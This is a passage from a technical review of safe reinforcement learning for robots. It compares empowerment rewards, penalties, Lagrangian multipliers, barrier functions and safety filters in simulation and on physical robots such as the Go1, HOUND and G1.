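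The paper reports no significance tests, but its success rates allow a rough check. If two agents were equally good and their flights independent, a gap as large as the one between 82% and 89% would occur about 23% of the time. A gap as large as the one between 82% and 92% would occur about 6% of the time, and one as large as that between 82% and 99% less than 0.01% of the time. Luck with the maps therefore can't explain the largest difference.

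Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the paper describes only one agent for each setting. The four agents' success rates are in the expected order, which would happen one time in 24 if the settings had no effect. This is some evidence against luck, but several training runs per setting would be much stronger.

Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they did not compare C-STEP with other safe-learning methods. The most useful comparison would be with a plain crash penalty, because C-STEP needs a simulator that recognises collisions, and a designer who has one could instead subtract points for each crash. The results show an improvement over a reward with no explicit penalty, but not whether the extra calculation is worthwhile.

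### What the coefficient $c$ does

If $V$ is the volume the drone can reach without a collision, the full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\ln(cV) = r_{\text{task}}\ln V + r_{\text{task}}\ln c$$

The second form shows that $c$ adds a multiple of the ordinary task reward and leaves the weight on empowerment unchanged. The multiple is 2.30 for $c = 10$, zero for $c = 1$ and −0.69 for $c = 0.5$. A lower $c$ makes the drone more cautious by reducing the weight on the task reward.

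For example, with $c = 10$, an agent earns 23% more reward in a roomy place where $V = 4$ than in a tighter one where $V = 2$ at the same distance from the goal. With $c = 1$, it earns twice as much in the roomy place, and with $c = 0.5$, it earns nothing in the tighter one.

The paper misstates the link between $c$ and the safety margin. Daubt and Redder write that if the average reward is positive after training, the reachable volume is larger than $c$ on average. But by their formula, the reward is positive when $cV > 1$, so the threshold is $1/c$, which gives a volume of 0.1 for $c = 10$, 1 for $c = 1$ and 2 for $c = 0.5$. This correction fits their statement that a lower $c$ is safer, whereas a threshold of $c$ would imply the opposite.

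Even with the right threshold, a positive average is a weak guarantee. The task reward gives more influence to states near the goal, and a large volume in one place can make up for a small one elsewhere. A drone could have a positive average and still pass through places where nearly every movement leads to a crash.

Below the threshold, the logarithm is negative and reverses the effect of the task reward. Suppose $c = 1$ and the goal is in a recess where $V = 0.5$. The drone then loses 0.69 points per step at the goal but only 0.09 points per step in an equally tight place 2 m away, so it scores higher by staying away. With $c = 10$, the logarithm is positive and the drone scores higher by approaching the same goal. Avoiding a cramped goal may be sensible in a crowded room, but it is a failure if the goal is a charging dock.

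A negative reward also gives the robot an incentive to crash again, since a collision ends the episode and stops further penalties. This problem does not seem to have affected the drone test, where success rates rose as $c$ fell. A designer could avoid the problem by replacing negative values of the logarithm with a small positive number, so that the robot still has a weak incentive to reach a cramped goal.

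### Predictive information in three learning tasks

In 2013, Zahedi and colleagues added predictive information to the task reward at several constant weights. Their learning algorithm makes a random change to the controller's settings, tests both this change and its opposite, and moves the settings towards the better one. Each update is called a batch.

The weight is a percentage of the highest possible task reward, which is 4,000 points in the cart-pole swing-up. A weight of 5% makes the highest possible predictive information worth 200 points, as much as balancing the pole in the centre for one second.

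| Task | Weights | Runs per setting | Effect of predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5% | 100 | Faster learning at first; no significant benefit overall |
| Walking with six legs | The same | 100 | No noticeable effect |
| Escaping from an arena with six legs | 0, 0.05, 1, 5 and 25% | 30 | Much faster learning; final performance equal or lower |

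On the cart-pole, adding predictive information to the reward sped up learning in the first 4,000 of 10,000 batches at every weight tested. Agents without it then overtook those with a weight of 5% and, after about 5,000 batches, had roughly caught up with those at 2.5% and 3.75%. Agents at 1.25% stayed ahead. These results are for the best of four controller designs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the choice of weight is critical and that the benefit is not significant.

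An agent that perfectly maximised the combined reward at the 5% weight would never give up more than 200 points of task reward, because it could not gain more than that from predictive information. Any larger loss must come from incomplete learning.

The walking robot had to get as far as possible from its starting point on flat ground. Its controller already suited the task, and small improvements in its gait immediately earned more reward. It learned well within 250 batches with every weight tested.

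The escape task was much harder. The robot started inside a walled arena and earned nothing unless it ended the 25-second episode outside. Its controller had 156 adjustable settings and no built-in walking pattern. Zahedi and colleagues compared how many batches the robot needed, on average, to get 5 m beyond the arena.

| Wall height | No predictive information | Weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 batches | 250 batches |
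| 0.1 m | 1,100 batches | 350 batches |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 batches | 1,000 batches |

The advantage grew from a factor of two to a factor of five as the walls got higher. According to Zahedi and colleagues, early changes to the controller rarely affect the reward in such a task, so the robot has little to learn from. A reward for varied movement keeps it trying new things until it first gets out.

Zahedi and colleagues also tested the entropy of the sensor readings alone, because if variety is what helps, a robot should not need the part of predictive information that favours predictable readings. On the cart-pole, entropy did better than predictive information, with every weight above zero improving both learning speed and overall performance. In the escape task, the two rewards performed about equally well.

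Zahedi and colleagues speculate that the simulated cart-pole is already so regular that there is no more predictability to find, and that subtracting the unpredictable part only dampens exploration. In the escape task, contact with the walls makes the readings less certain, so a robot has more regularities to discover.

After enough training, escaping robots with an intrinsic reward performed no better than those without one, and sometimes worse. Part of the loss may come from the learning settings, which Zahedi and colleagues tuned without an intrinsic reward and then kept fixed. These settings favoured the robots trained on the task reward alone, which makes the early speedup from the intrinsic reward more convincing.

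These experiments provide almost no evidence about safety, because they did not count falls or hard impacts. The hardest task even rewarded the robot for leaving an enclosure, which would have been a violation if the walls had been built to keep it in.

### Fixed penalties

Experiments with ordinary penalties measure unsafe behaviour directly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle. With a weight of 1, the robot earned as much reward as it could but had very high safety costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

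This resembles the sudden change of route in the two-route example, but the cause may be different. At a weight of 5, the robot failed to learn the task, so the best policy at that weight might still earn reward. A large penalty can discourage movements that an agent must practise before it can make them safely.

The right weight also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent that adapts to new tasks using the experience in its input, without changing its network. For each of five environments, a fixed rule selected the penalty weight with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce the return. The selected weights were 0.3 in three environments, 1 in another and 10 in the last. In one of the three environments with a weight of 0.3, no tested weight met the return condition, so the paper used the one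 that came closest.

With these weights, fixed penalties achieved about the same return as an adaptive multiplier. The adaptive version's return was 9% higher in one environment and 5% lower in another, with smaller differences in the other three. With three seeds per environment, these differences are weak evidence that either version achieves a higher return. However, finding a good fixed weight took a separate search in each environment.

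Other recent work favours adaptive weights on safety. *OSIL* (2026), a method that learns from recorded behaviour, tested five penalty coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a simulated robot, using each either as a fixed weight or as a setting in an adaptive rule. The adaptive version consistently learned policies with lower safety costs, but it too was sensitive to the coefficient, so it still required choosing one.

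A weight can even lose its meaning inside the learning algorithm. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robots that follow instructions in language, uses an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and scales their scores by how much they vary. Suppose every attempt earns the same task reward, but some have higher safety costs. If the algorithm combines reward and penalty before scaling, the penalty weight cancels out:

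$$\frac{-\lambda(c_i - \bar c)}{\lambda\,\sigma_c} = -\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of attempt $i$, $\bar c$ the average cost and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation. A weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as a weight of 10. SafeDojo scales the reward and the cost separately before combining them, so the weight still has an effect in this case. The paper also states that a manually chosen weight makes the trade-off sensitive, but gives this as a reason for its design, not as an experimental finding.

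### Adaptive multipliers on Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, testing five algorithms on all 18 main Safety Gym environments. Four were versions of PPO and of TRPO, another common learning algorithm, each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. The fifth was CPO, the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which recalculates a penalty coefficient at every update. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and ran each algorithm with three seeds per environment.

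The table gives the results relative to ordinary PPO.

| Algorithm | Task return | Safety cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multipliers almost eliminated costs above the limit, but agents lost roughly 70–75% of their task return. They lost more where hazards were denser. TRPO with a multiplier earned about half of PPO's return in the easier environments and 15% in the harder ones.

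For the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier got no reward, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk and do the task. The multiplier version's low safety cost is therefore weak evidence that it learned to act safely. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that the results do not show the best each method can do.

CPO exceeded the limits in almost every environment, although it had nearly met them in the simpler tasks of 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to approximation errors. A safety result from a simple task may therefore not hold even in a harder simulation.

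*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit from 25 to zero on Safety Gym tasks, and the Lagrangian methods no longer earned a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. The update rule may also contribute. The measured cost can never be below zero, so with a limit of zero the multiplier can never fall, and every accident in early training permanently increases the penalty.

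Multipliers also allow violations while they adjust. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that Lagrangian training often breaks the constraints in practice because the current multiplier may still be too low for a safe policy. The paper describes the method as potentially unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found that costs overshot the limit or swung around it in most Safety Gym environments. The usual multiplier adds up past excesses, so it can stay too low after costs rise and too high after they fall. The paper adds a term for the current excess:

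$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\ K_I \sum_{j \le k}\left(J_c^{(j)} - d\right) + K_P\left(J_c^{(k)} - d\right)\right)$$

Here $J_c^{(k)}$ is the cost in round $k$ and $d$ is the limit. The constant $K_I$ is the step size of the usual multiplier, while $K_P$ sets how strongly the multiplier reacts to the latest cost. With $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1, agents achieved a combination of high returns and relatively low costs that no tested step size of the usual multiplier had produced. Each result was an average of four runs.

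The 2020 paper also found that a larger $K_I$ made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared. Ji and colleagues' guidance for Safety-Gymnasium, however, warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation. Both can be right for different ranges of the learning rate. A learned policy changes gradually, so a faster multiplier can respond early to a rising cost, but one that is too fast may overreact to noise. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also found Lagrangian methods sensitive to this learning rate, in tests on a car with a speed limit and in a driving simulator.

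### Weights that change during training

Rifel proposes a safety weight that starts high and then relaxes, a schedule that a Lagrangian multiplier with a high starting value can follow. Ji and colleagues advise that a high starting value makes exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. This supports Rifel's expectation that high early penalties make training safer, but not the hope that they also speed it up.

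Zahedi and colleagues kept their weight constant because they wanted robots whose intrinsic motivation would never fade. After seeing the lower final performance, they recommended trying a weight that falls over time. This might keep the early speedup and avoid the later loss, but they did not test it. Their reward was also not a safety penalty.

Guerrier and colleagues tested a fading filter, which comes closer to Rifel's plan, but their collision penalty never faded. Lipton and colleagues did the opposite with intrinsic fear, raising the weight from zero. Their agents still had fewer failures in several tasks, so a safety term can work without a high initial weight.

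The 2023 study with a cost limit of zero used another schedule for its own method, keeping a safety multiplier fixed during training to encourage exploration and then adjusting it for each test. This order makes sense for a robot trained entirely in simulation, because violations during training do no damage. The robot had fewer violations in the final tests than in training, which the paper attributes to the adjustment. But the final tests also replaced randomly sampled actions with the policy's average action, and that change alone may have made the robot safer.

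### Does more safety mean less speed?

Rifel expected lower weights to improve task performance but increase risk, and the benchmark results support this. On Safety Gym, agents without a safety term earned far more reward and had far more violations. In the drone test, however, the more cautious agents completed the task more often.

The difference probably comes from what happens after an accident. On Safety Gym, an episode continues for its full 1,000 steps, and some hazards are only circles marked on the floor, so a robot can drive through them and keep collecting reward. The drone's flight ends when it hits something, so avoiding collisions is part of the task. A safety term can then reinforce behaviour that the task already rewards, and the remaining drawback is a longer flight.

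The slower flights do not show whether learning was also slower. Daubt and Redder show a learning curve for $c = 1$ but do not compare its speed with that of the drone without C-STEP. The clearest evidence on learning speed comes from the escape task, where a small weight on predictive information made learning up to five times faster, while final performance was equal or lower. Rifel expected the opposite effect on speed, with higher weights slowing learning. The escape study did not measure violations, so it does not show whether faster learning was also safer.

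The trade-off also depends on the learning algorithm. *SHAPO* (2026) modifies existing algorithms to favour policies whose performance is less sensitive to small changes in the network. The paper varied the starting multiplier and other settings, and compared the best combinations of return and safety cost with and without the modification. The modified algorithms achieved better combinations in every test, including those on Safety Gym navigation tasks. Part of the return that agents lose at a given safety level is therefore due to imperfect learning, and a designer may be able to recover it without accepting more risk.

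SHAPO also reports the cost of the worst episodes. On two simulated walking robots, both the original and the modified algorithms lowered the average cost, but only the modified ones consistently lowered the cost of the worst episodes. Two weights with the same average cost can therefore carry different risks of a serious accident, and most of the comparisons above report only averages.

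## From test environments to physical robots

Almost all the results so far come from simulation, and a safety reward that works there can still fail on a physical robot. The trained policy may fail because the robot behaves differently from its simulation. The reward may work for a pendulum or a maze but be of little use for training a robot with a dozen joints. Or the robot may do its job well but have as many accidents as one trained without the reward. Evidence of transfer can therefore concern the policy, the method or the safety gain. A video of a robot climbing stairs is evidence that its policy transfers, but it does not show whether a safety reward prevented any falls.

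### What changes on hardware

Extra dimensions are mainly a problem for the two information measures. The Unitree Go1, a small robot dog, has 12 motorised joints. If each joint could only turn forwards, turn backwards or hold still, the robot would have 531,441 possible actions at every step. At 50 steps per second, looking a tenth of a second ahead would involve about $4 \times 10^{28}$ action sequences, which is too many to calculate empowerment exactly.

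Sampling also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. The 150 simulated paths in Daubt and Redder's drone test can roughly outline a region in three dimensions, but a box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners, far more than the number of paths. A barrier penalty on joint angles is hardly affected, because 12 joints with two limits each need only 24 terms.

Sensor noise and delay matter most for barriers, which depend on the distance to the boundary. If a robot approaches a safety boundary at 1 m per second and its distance reading is 0.05 seconds old, it is 5 cm closer than the reading indicates. At a true distance of 10 cm with $\alpha = 5$ per second, the control barrier condition should limit its speed to 0.5 m per second, but the old reading gives a limit of 0.75 m per second. Noise also affects empowerment. In the pendulum calculation, a change in the noise level could reverse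 the ranking of two states, so a robot trained in a simulation with overly accurate sensors may learn to prefer the wrong states.

Model errors do the most harm to rewards based on reachable states, such as C-STEP. The robot on a track from the earlier example needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. On a dusty floor, where it decelerates at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m. If it is 1.1 m from the wall, a simulator that still uses the original friction would find collision-free paths, but the physical robot would hit the wall. A limit on a joint's angle stays correct when the friction changes, even if the policy brakes at the wrong time.

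Training on a physical robot can damage it, whichever reward is used. Intrinsic fear needs examples of catastrophes. An agent that estimates empowerment from experience also needs them to learn that a broken robot has no options left.

### Varied physics in simulation

Training wholly in simulation removes the risk of damage and provides far more practice. Kim and colleagues trained policies for HOUND, a 45 kg four-legged robot, with 400 simulated copies that each moved for 4 seconds per round over 10,000 rounds. The training covered about 185 days of movement and took 5 hours on one computer. Researchers call the transfer "zero-shot" when a policy then runs on the physical robot without further training.

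Simulation also makes some rewards easier to calculate. A reward is needed only during training, so it can use information that the physical robot will never have. HOUND's penalty for lifting its feet too little used the exact height of the ground around each foot, although the physical robot walks without cameras. Similarly, a robot trained with C-STEP would not need to simulate any paths after training.

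A safety filter, by contrast, needs the location of the boundary while the robot moves. Yang and colleagues give noisy state estimates and limited computing power as reasons for not running a filter on their humanoid.

The usual defence against wrong models is domain randomisation, or varying the simulated robot and its surroundings during training. The policy has to work across the range of variations, which should include the physical robot. Nilaksh and colleagues varied the Go1's body mass, motor strength, joint calibration and ground friction, as well as the bounciness of contacts and the strength and direction of gravity.

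*Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) describes the current practice of giving each sensor channel random noise plus a constant error that the program redraws for every episode. The constant error matters because a policy can average out random noise over several readings, but not the error of a joint sensor that is always two degrees off. The training also included delays and pushes of varying length. The finished policy ran on a Unitree B1, a larger robot dog, which crawled under obstacles and opened doors without using cameras.

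Randomisation exposes the policy during training to the risk that the model is wrong. If the floor is dusty in 10% of episodes, a robot that always brakes 1.1 m from the wall will crash in those episodes. Whether it learns to brake earlier depends on the penalty for a crash, as in the example with two routes. If the designer underestimates how slippery the real floor can be, the policy may still crash on it.

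A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *LoComposition* (2026) presents a method for walking over rough terrain and tests a version of it without limits on the motors and other hardware. That version appeared to handle difficult ground, but it did so by exploiting simulator inaccuracies and breaking limits that the physical robot needs.

### From the cart-pole to the Go1

Nilaksh and colleagues took one form of barrier reward from the cart-pole, through simulated walking robots, to a physical Go1. With a step length of $\Delta t$, their reward is approximately

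$$r' = r_{\text{task}} + \frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha\, h(s')$$

where $h$ is positive inside the limits. The middle term is a difference in potential without the discount factor, like the shaping reward that Jeon and colleagues used for a humanoid. The last term is an ordinary reward, so the reward as a whole is not potential-based and can change the best policy. In a task with a finish, the steady bonus could also make the agent loiter.

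The speedup of 1.4 to 2.8 times and the saving in energy both varied with the barrier and the robot. On the cart-pole, the policy with the quadratic barrier used 59% as much energy as the one with the ordinary reward, and the policy with the exponential barrier used 79%. On a simulated humanoid, the exponential barrier made learning 1.56 times faster, while the quadratic barrier did no worse than the ordinary reward. Nilaksh and colleagues repeated these experiments with ten random seeds, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck in a single run.

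The effort figure for walking robots is the energy used in an episode divided by the square of the average speed. With the exponential barrier, the humanoid's figure was about 49% of the original, but a robot that used the same energy and ran 43% faster would get the same result. A lower figure means more efficient running, but not necessarily less strain on the motors.

For the Go1, the barrier limited the joint angles to the range in the robot's specifications. In simulation, the policy with the barrier followed commands for speed, angle and jump height more accurately, and used 78% as much energy. Its commands to the motors were also smoother and less extreme.

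With the policy trained on the ordinary reward, the physical robot moved unsteadily, especially its front right leg. It fell while carrying out basic commands and then got up by itself. With the barrier policy, the robot followed the remote control without falling, even though that policy had trained for half as many episodes (2,500 compared with 5,000).

This comparison is valuable because both policies ran on the same kind of physical robot. But Nilaksh and colleagues describe the runs and show samples without reporting the number of trials or the rate of falls. They also do not report how often the physical robot's joints exceeded their limits, which the barrier penalised. A robot can fall with every joint inside its range, so fewer falls would be a side effect of steadier movement.

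The ordinary reward may also have been a weak baseline, because it scored only speed, angle and jump height. Rewards for walking robots often include penalties for jerky commands, high torque and slipping feet, as Kim and colleagues' standard reward does. Such penalties might have steadied the Go1 as well as the barrier did.

### Style limits on HOUND

Kim and colleagues used relaxed logarithmic barriers to give HOUND a particular style of movement. The barriers constrained step timing, foot height, body height, and joint angles and speeds. Another barrier applied to the task itself, with a steep penalty if the robot's speed differed from the commanded speed by more than 0.4 m per second. A separate standard reward encouraged accurate and smooth movement.

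Each of the two rewards has its own critic, a network that estimates how much of that reward the agent can still collect. For every action, the program calculates how much better the outcome was than each critic's estimate, rescales the two results to a similar size, and adds them. This keeps the steep barrier penalties from outweighing the standard reward. According to Kim and colleagues, it also prevents the robot from ending episodes early to avoid the penalties.

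Multiplying all the barrier weights by ten would not make the robot more cautious, because the rescaling would cancel the change, in the same way that a penalty weight can cancel out in SafeDojo's calculation. To make it more cautious, a designer would have to tighten the limits or change $\delta$, the margin at which the barrier becomes quadratic. The earlier test of $\delta$, in 2,000 simulated environments, measured only how well the robot followed commands, so it does not show how $\delta$ affects caution.

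In simulation, Kim and colleagues trained ten policies with barriers and ten with a reward based on earlier work, and tested each from 100 starting conditions. The policies with barriers learned to walk in fewer rounds. On high steps, the other policies got worse as training continued and eventually stood still.

The physical robots then performed impressively:

| Task | Result on the physical robot |
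|---|---|
| Climbing a high step | 58 cm with HOUND and 67 cm with its successor, HOUND2, in five out of five attempts each |
| Galloping on a treadmill | 4.67 m per second |
| Running on two legs | 3.6 m per second |
| Carrying a load on two legs | 7.5 kg |

These results show that policies trained with barrier rewards can work on heavy machines. They are weaker evidence about reliability, since five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Kim and colleagues also used a different policy for each task and compared their method with the older reward only in simulation.

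The researchers checked how long each of the robot's feet stayed on the ground per stride. When HOUND galloped at 1.26 m per second, this time was 0.40 seconds, inside the preferred range of 0.29 to 0.43 seconds. At 4.67 m per second, it was 0.11 seconds, inside the preferred range of 0.10 to 0.19 seconds. The barrier therefore seems to have still influenced the gait after the transfer to the robot. But the barriers were only meant to guide style, and a foot that stays down slightly too long is not necessarily dangerous.

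*LoComposition* suggests that the choice between guiding and enforcing matters a lot when a limit protects the machine. It compared a version of its policy that had penalties for exceeding hardware limits with one that had constraints. The version with penalties broke the torque limit about 15 times as often, and its largest excess was 37.8 newton metres, about 14 times as large as with constraints. A higher penalty weight might have narrowed the gap. The physical trials, on a Unitree Go2, used only the final policy with constraints, so they do not show whether the gap also exists on hardware.

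### A penalty and a filter on the G1

Yang and colleagues combined a barrier penalty with a safety filter, and their simulated tests show what each contributes. Every training step has four parts:

1. The policy proposes a velocity.
2. The filter finds the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. Because there is only one condition at a time, a short formula gives the answer, which makes it practical to train thousands of simulated robots at once.
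3. The simulated robot moves at the filtered velocity.
4. The robot receives its ordinary reward plus a penalty that depends on the original proposal.

The penalty enters the reward as

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\left(\dot h + \alpha h,\ 0\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\|v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin would change at the proposed velocity $v_{\text{policy}}$, and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered velocity. The first term measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition. The rest becomes more negative as the filter's correction grows, but never falls below −1. A proposal that needs no correction has no penalty.

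Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and its policy outputs a velocity of 1 m per second straight towards it. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 m per second, so the filter halves the robot's speed. The first term is then −0.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the value used in the navigation test, the rest is −0.63.

The navigation test multiplied the sum by 100, so the penalty for this one proposal would be 113 points. The robot earns 20 points per step at full speed towards the goal and loses only 1 point for hitting an obstacle. A robot with only the ordinary reward therefore has little reason to avoid collisions, apart from the progress it might lose afterwards.

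The test used a point-like robot whose velocity the agent sets directly. Yang and colleagues placed the start, goal and obstacles at random and tested every version in 1,000 new environments.

| Version in training | Filter in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and filter | On | 99.0% |
| Penalty and filter | Off | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Off | 91.9% |
| Filter only | On | 98.8% |
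| Filter only | Off | 38.7% |
| Neither | Off | 51.4% |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the final policy's ability to avoid obstacles without a filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance. When tested without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had it. Similarly, Guerrier and colleagues found that a robot trained with a filter later drove through the obstacle.

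Adding the filter to the penalty also prevented violations during training and made learning faster. It may have made the final policy more robust too. Yang and colleagues tested the policies without a filter while adding random disturbances scaled to 20% of the robot's top speed. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone. If the two policies were equally good and the trials independent, a gap this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time, though different training runs could still give different results.

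About 1% of the runs failed even with the filter on, although Yang and colleagues' proof covers this kind of robot. The proof requires a smooth barrier function, but the one used in the test measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so it has a kink wherever two of them are equally near. The proof does not cover these places, though they may not explain the failures.

Yang and colleagues needed new barriers for the G1 humanoid. For obstacles, they treated the robot as a point moving across the floor and used its distance from the nearest obstacle. For stairs, they used the distance between the moving foot and the next vertical face, so that the robot would not catch its toe. The policy controlled the 12 joints of the lower body 50 times per second.

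On the physical G1, a camera located the obstacles and the program treated them as cylinders. The robot went around them even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm steps without using the camera. The same method worked on several flights of concrete stairs outdoors. No filter was running in any of these trials.

The only test that compared policies on the robot used 30 cm stairs. The policy trained with the barrier penalty and filter climbed them, while the policy trained with neither caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues do not give success rates for the physical trials, and they did not test the penalty alone on the robot. For the stairs, they had also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for forceful foot contact. If the comparison policy lacked these two changes as well, the barrier penalty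 and filter may explain only part of the difference.

### Empowerment and skill discovery on robots

In 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani wrote in *Empowerment* that researchers still had very little experience with empowerment on physical robots. They knew of one basic demonstration on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They considered continuous movement and real-time calculation the main requirements for robotics. Training in simulation has since made real-time calculation less pressing, because a trained policy can act without recalculating empowerment.

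Even so, the tests of empowerment as a safety reward have not extended to physical robots. Zhao and colleagues used only simulated systems in their comparison, which included Karl and colleagues' 2019 method. Daubt and Redder also tested C-STEP only in simulation, and they call validation on physical hardware essential future work. By October 2026, no trial had been found that counted a physical robot's violations with and without an empowerment reward.

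*An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) used empowerment to help a robot arm learn to lift objects. The arm learned faster than with several other intrinsic rewards, especially when lifting cylinders and spheres. With empowerment, it learned to pick up a cylinder directly from above, while an agent with a reward based on prediction errors knocked the cylinder over first. This may be a sign of gentler behaviour, but the comparison measured success at lifting, and the reward did not penalise knocking things over.

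Skill discovery, which is closely related to empowerment, has come much further on hardware. As *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) explains, it typically maximises the mutual information between a skill and some aspect of the resulting movement. The policy receives the skill's label as an input. If a robot uses eight skills equally often and each takes it to a different place, the mutual information between skill and place is 3 bits.

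Skill discovery and empowerment both favour actions with distinguishable effects. Empowerment as a reward draws the robot towards states with many options, whereas skill discovery teaches it a varied set of behaviours. If a robot has already learned seven ways of walking, rolling onto its back would serve skill discovery as well as an eighth way of walking, because it is easy to distinguish from the other seven skills. Success at skill discovery is therefore only indirect evidence for empowerment, and hardly evidence for safety.

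*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) brought the method to D'Kitty, an inexpensive four-legged robot with 12 joints. Most earlier methods needed too much practice for a physical robot, but the paper's version, off-DADS, learns more from the same amount of experience. The robot discovered several ways of moving without a task reward or demonstrations, although the researchers chose which quantities the skills should vary, such as the robot's position on the floor.

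In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) later trained a policy in simulation for ANYmal, another four-legged robot, and transferred it to the physical robot. The robot could walk accurately to arbitrary points without further training. "Constrained" refers to a distance constraint on the representation of skills, not a limit on accidents. The training also included standard rewards for well-behaved movement, so the stable gait was not due to the intrinsic reward alone.

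The 2024 survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* cites another success from 2023, in which a physical four-legged robot learned to combine walking with handling objects. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses the approach to aid exploration. The main results in this line of work concern the variety and accuracy of movement, and do not show that the intrinsic reward reduces falls or collisions.

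### Policy, method and safety gain

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of transfer than for others.

| Reward | Policy on a physical robot | Method beyond simple tests | Safety gain on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier penalty | Go1, HOUND and G1 | From the cart-pole to the Go1, and from flat navigation to the G1 | Steadier movement in described trials, but no violation rates |
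| Empowerment | No safety policy found | A simulated drone | None found |
| Skill discovery | ANYmal | Learning on D'Kitty | Not established |
| Predictive information | A pre-adapted robot in a study with people | Continuous adaptation on the same robot | Not established; the study measured people's impressions |

In the study with people, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, one version of the robot kept adapting to maximise predictive information, while the other had adapted beforehand and then stayed fixed.

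Barrier penalties have by far the best record, partly because they are easier to move to a new machine. A designer can take the joint limits from the manufacturer's specifications. However, the G1 results come from training with both a penalty and a filter, so they are not evidence that a penalty alone would have worked as well on the robot.

Other research shows that hardware trials can measure safety more thoroughly. *SafeMind* (2026) used more than 20,000 episodes to estimate how reliably its controller stayed within safety limits, and tested it on two kinds of physical robot dog with all computing on board. Its comparisons include ordinary safety filters and other learning methods. The controller uses barrier functions to choose actions, so the results do not carry over to intrinsic rewards. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), which studies robots that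 keep learning while they operate, records falls and collisions separately from success and travel time.

A small test can be enough to detect a large safety gain. Suppose the G1 had the same success rates as the point-like robot, about 93% with the combined training and 51% with the ordinary reward. Twenty trials with each policy would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Confirming the smaller gap between 91.7% and 87.6% with the same reliability would take about 900 trials with each policy, which is easy in simulation but a lot of work with a humanoid robot.

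## When the agent's safety and other people's safety differ

A robot can stay upright and avoid every obstacle but still leave the people around it worse off. Empowerment measures only the agent's own options, so it can stay high while other people lose theirs.

Suppose a robot works in a large hall, and a person stands just inside the doorway of a side room of two by two cells. In three steps, the person can reach nine cells (the four cells of the room, the doorway and four cells of the hall), which gives 3.17 bits of empowerment. The robot then pushes a heavy box into the doorway. The person cannot move the box and is left with four cells, or 2 bits. The robot was always too wide for the doorway, and it can still reach every cell of the hall. If it senses only its own position and its horizon covers the hall, its empowerment and intrinsic reward do not change.

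A robot that also sensed the box's position would lose some empowerment, because it cannot pull the box out again. But it would lose just as much by wedging the box into an empty alcove, so the loss does not depend on the person.

Trapping a person could even raise a robot's empowerment. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) simulated a robot near a moving person. When the robot cannot predict the person's movements, the results of its own actions become noisier, which lowers its empowerment. Shutting the person in a side room removes this noise.

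### Side effects that empowerment misses

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers penalising an agent for losing empowerment and concludes that this would miss some side effects. In the paper's example, a customer eats any dish that reaches the end of a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt, while a vase that reaches the end breaks. If the agent swaps the sushi for a vase, it loses access to the states with an intact vase but keeps those with an uneaten dish. Its empowerment may stay the same because it can still reach as many states as before, in which case it would receive no penalty for the broken vase.

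They propose a penalty that depends on which states the agent can no longer reach:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\right)$$

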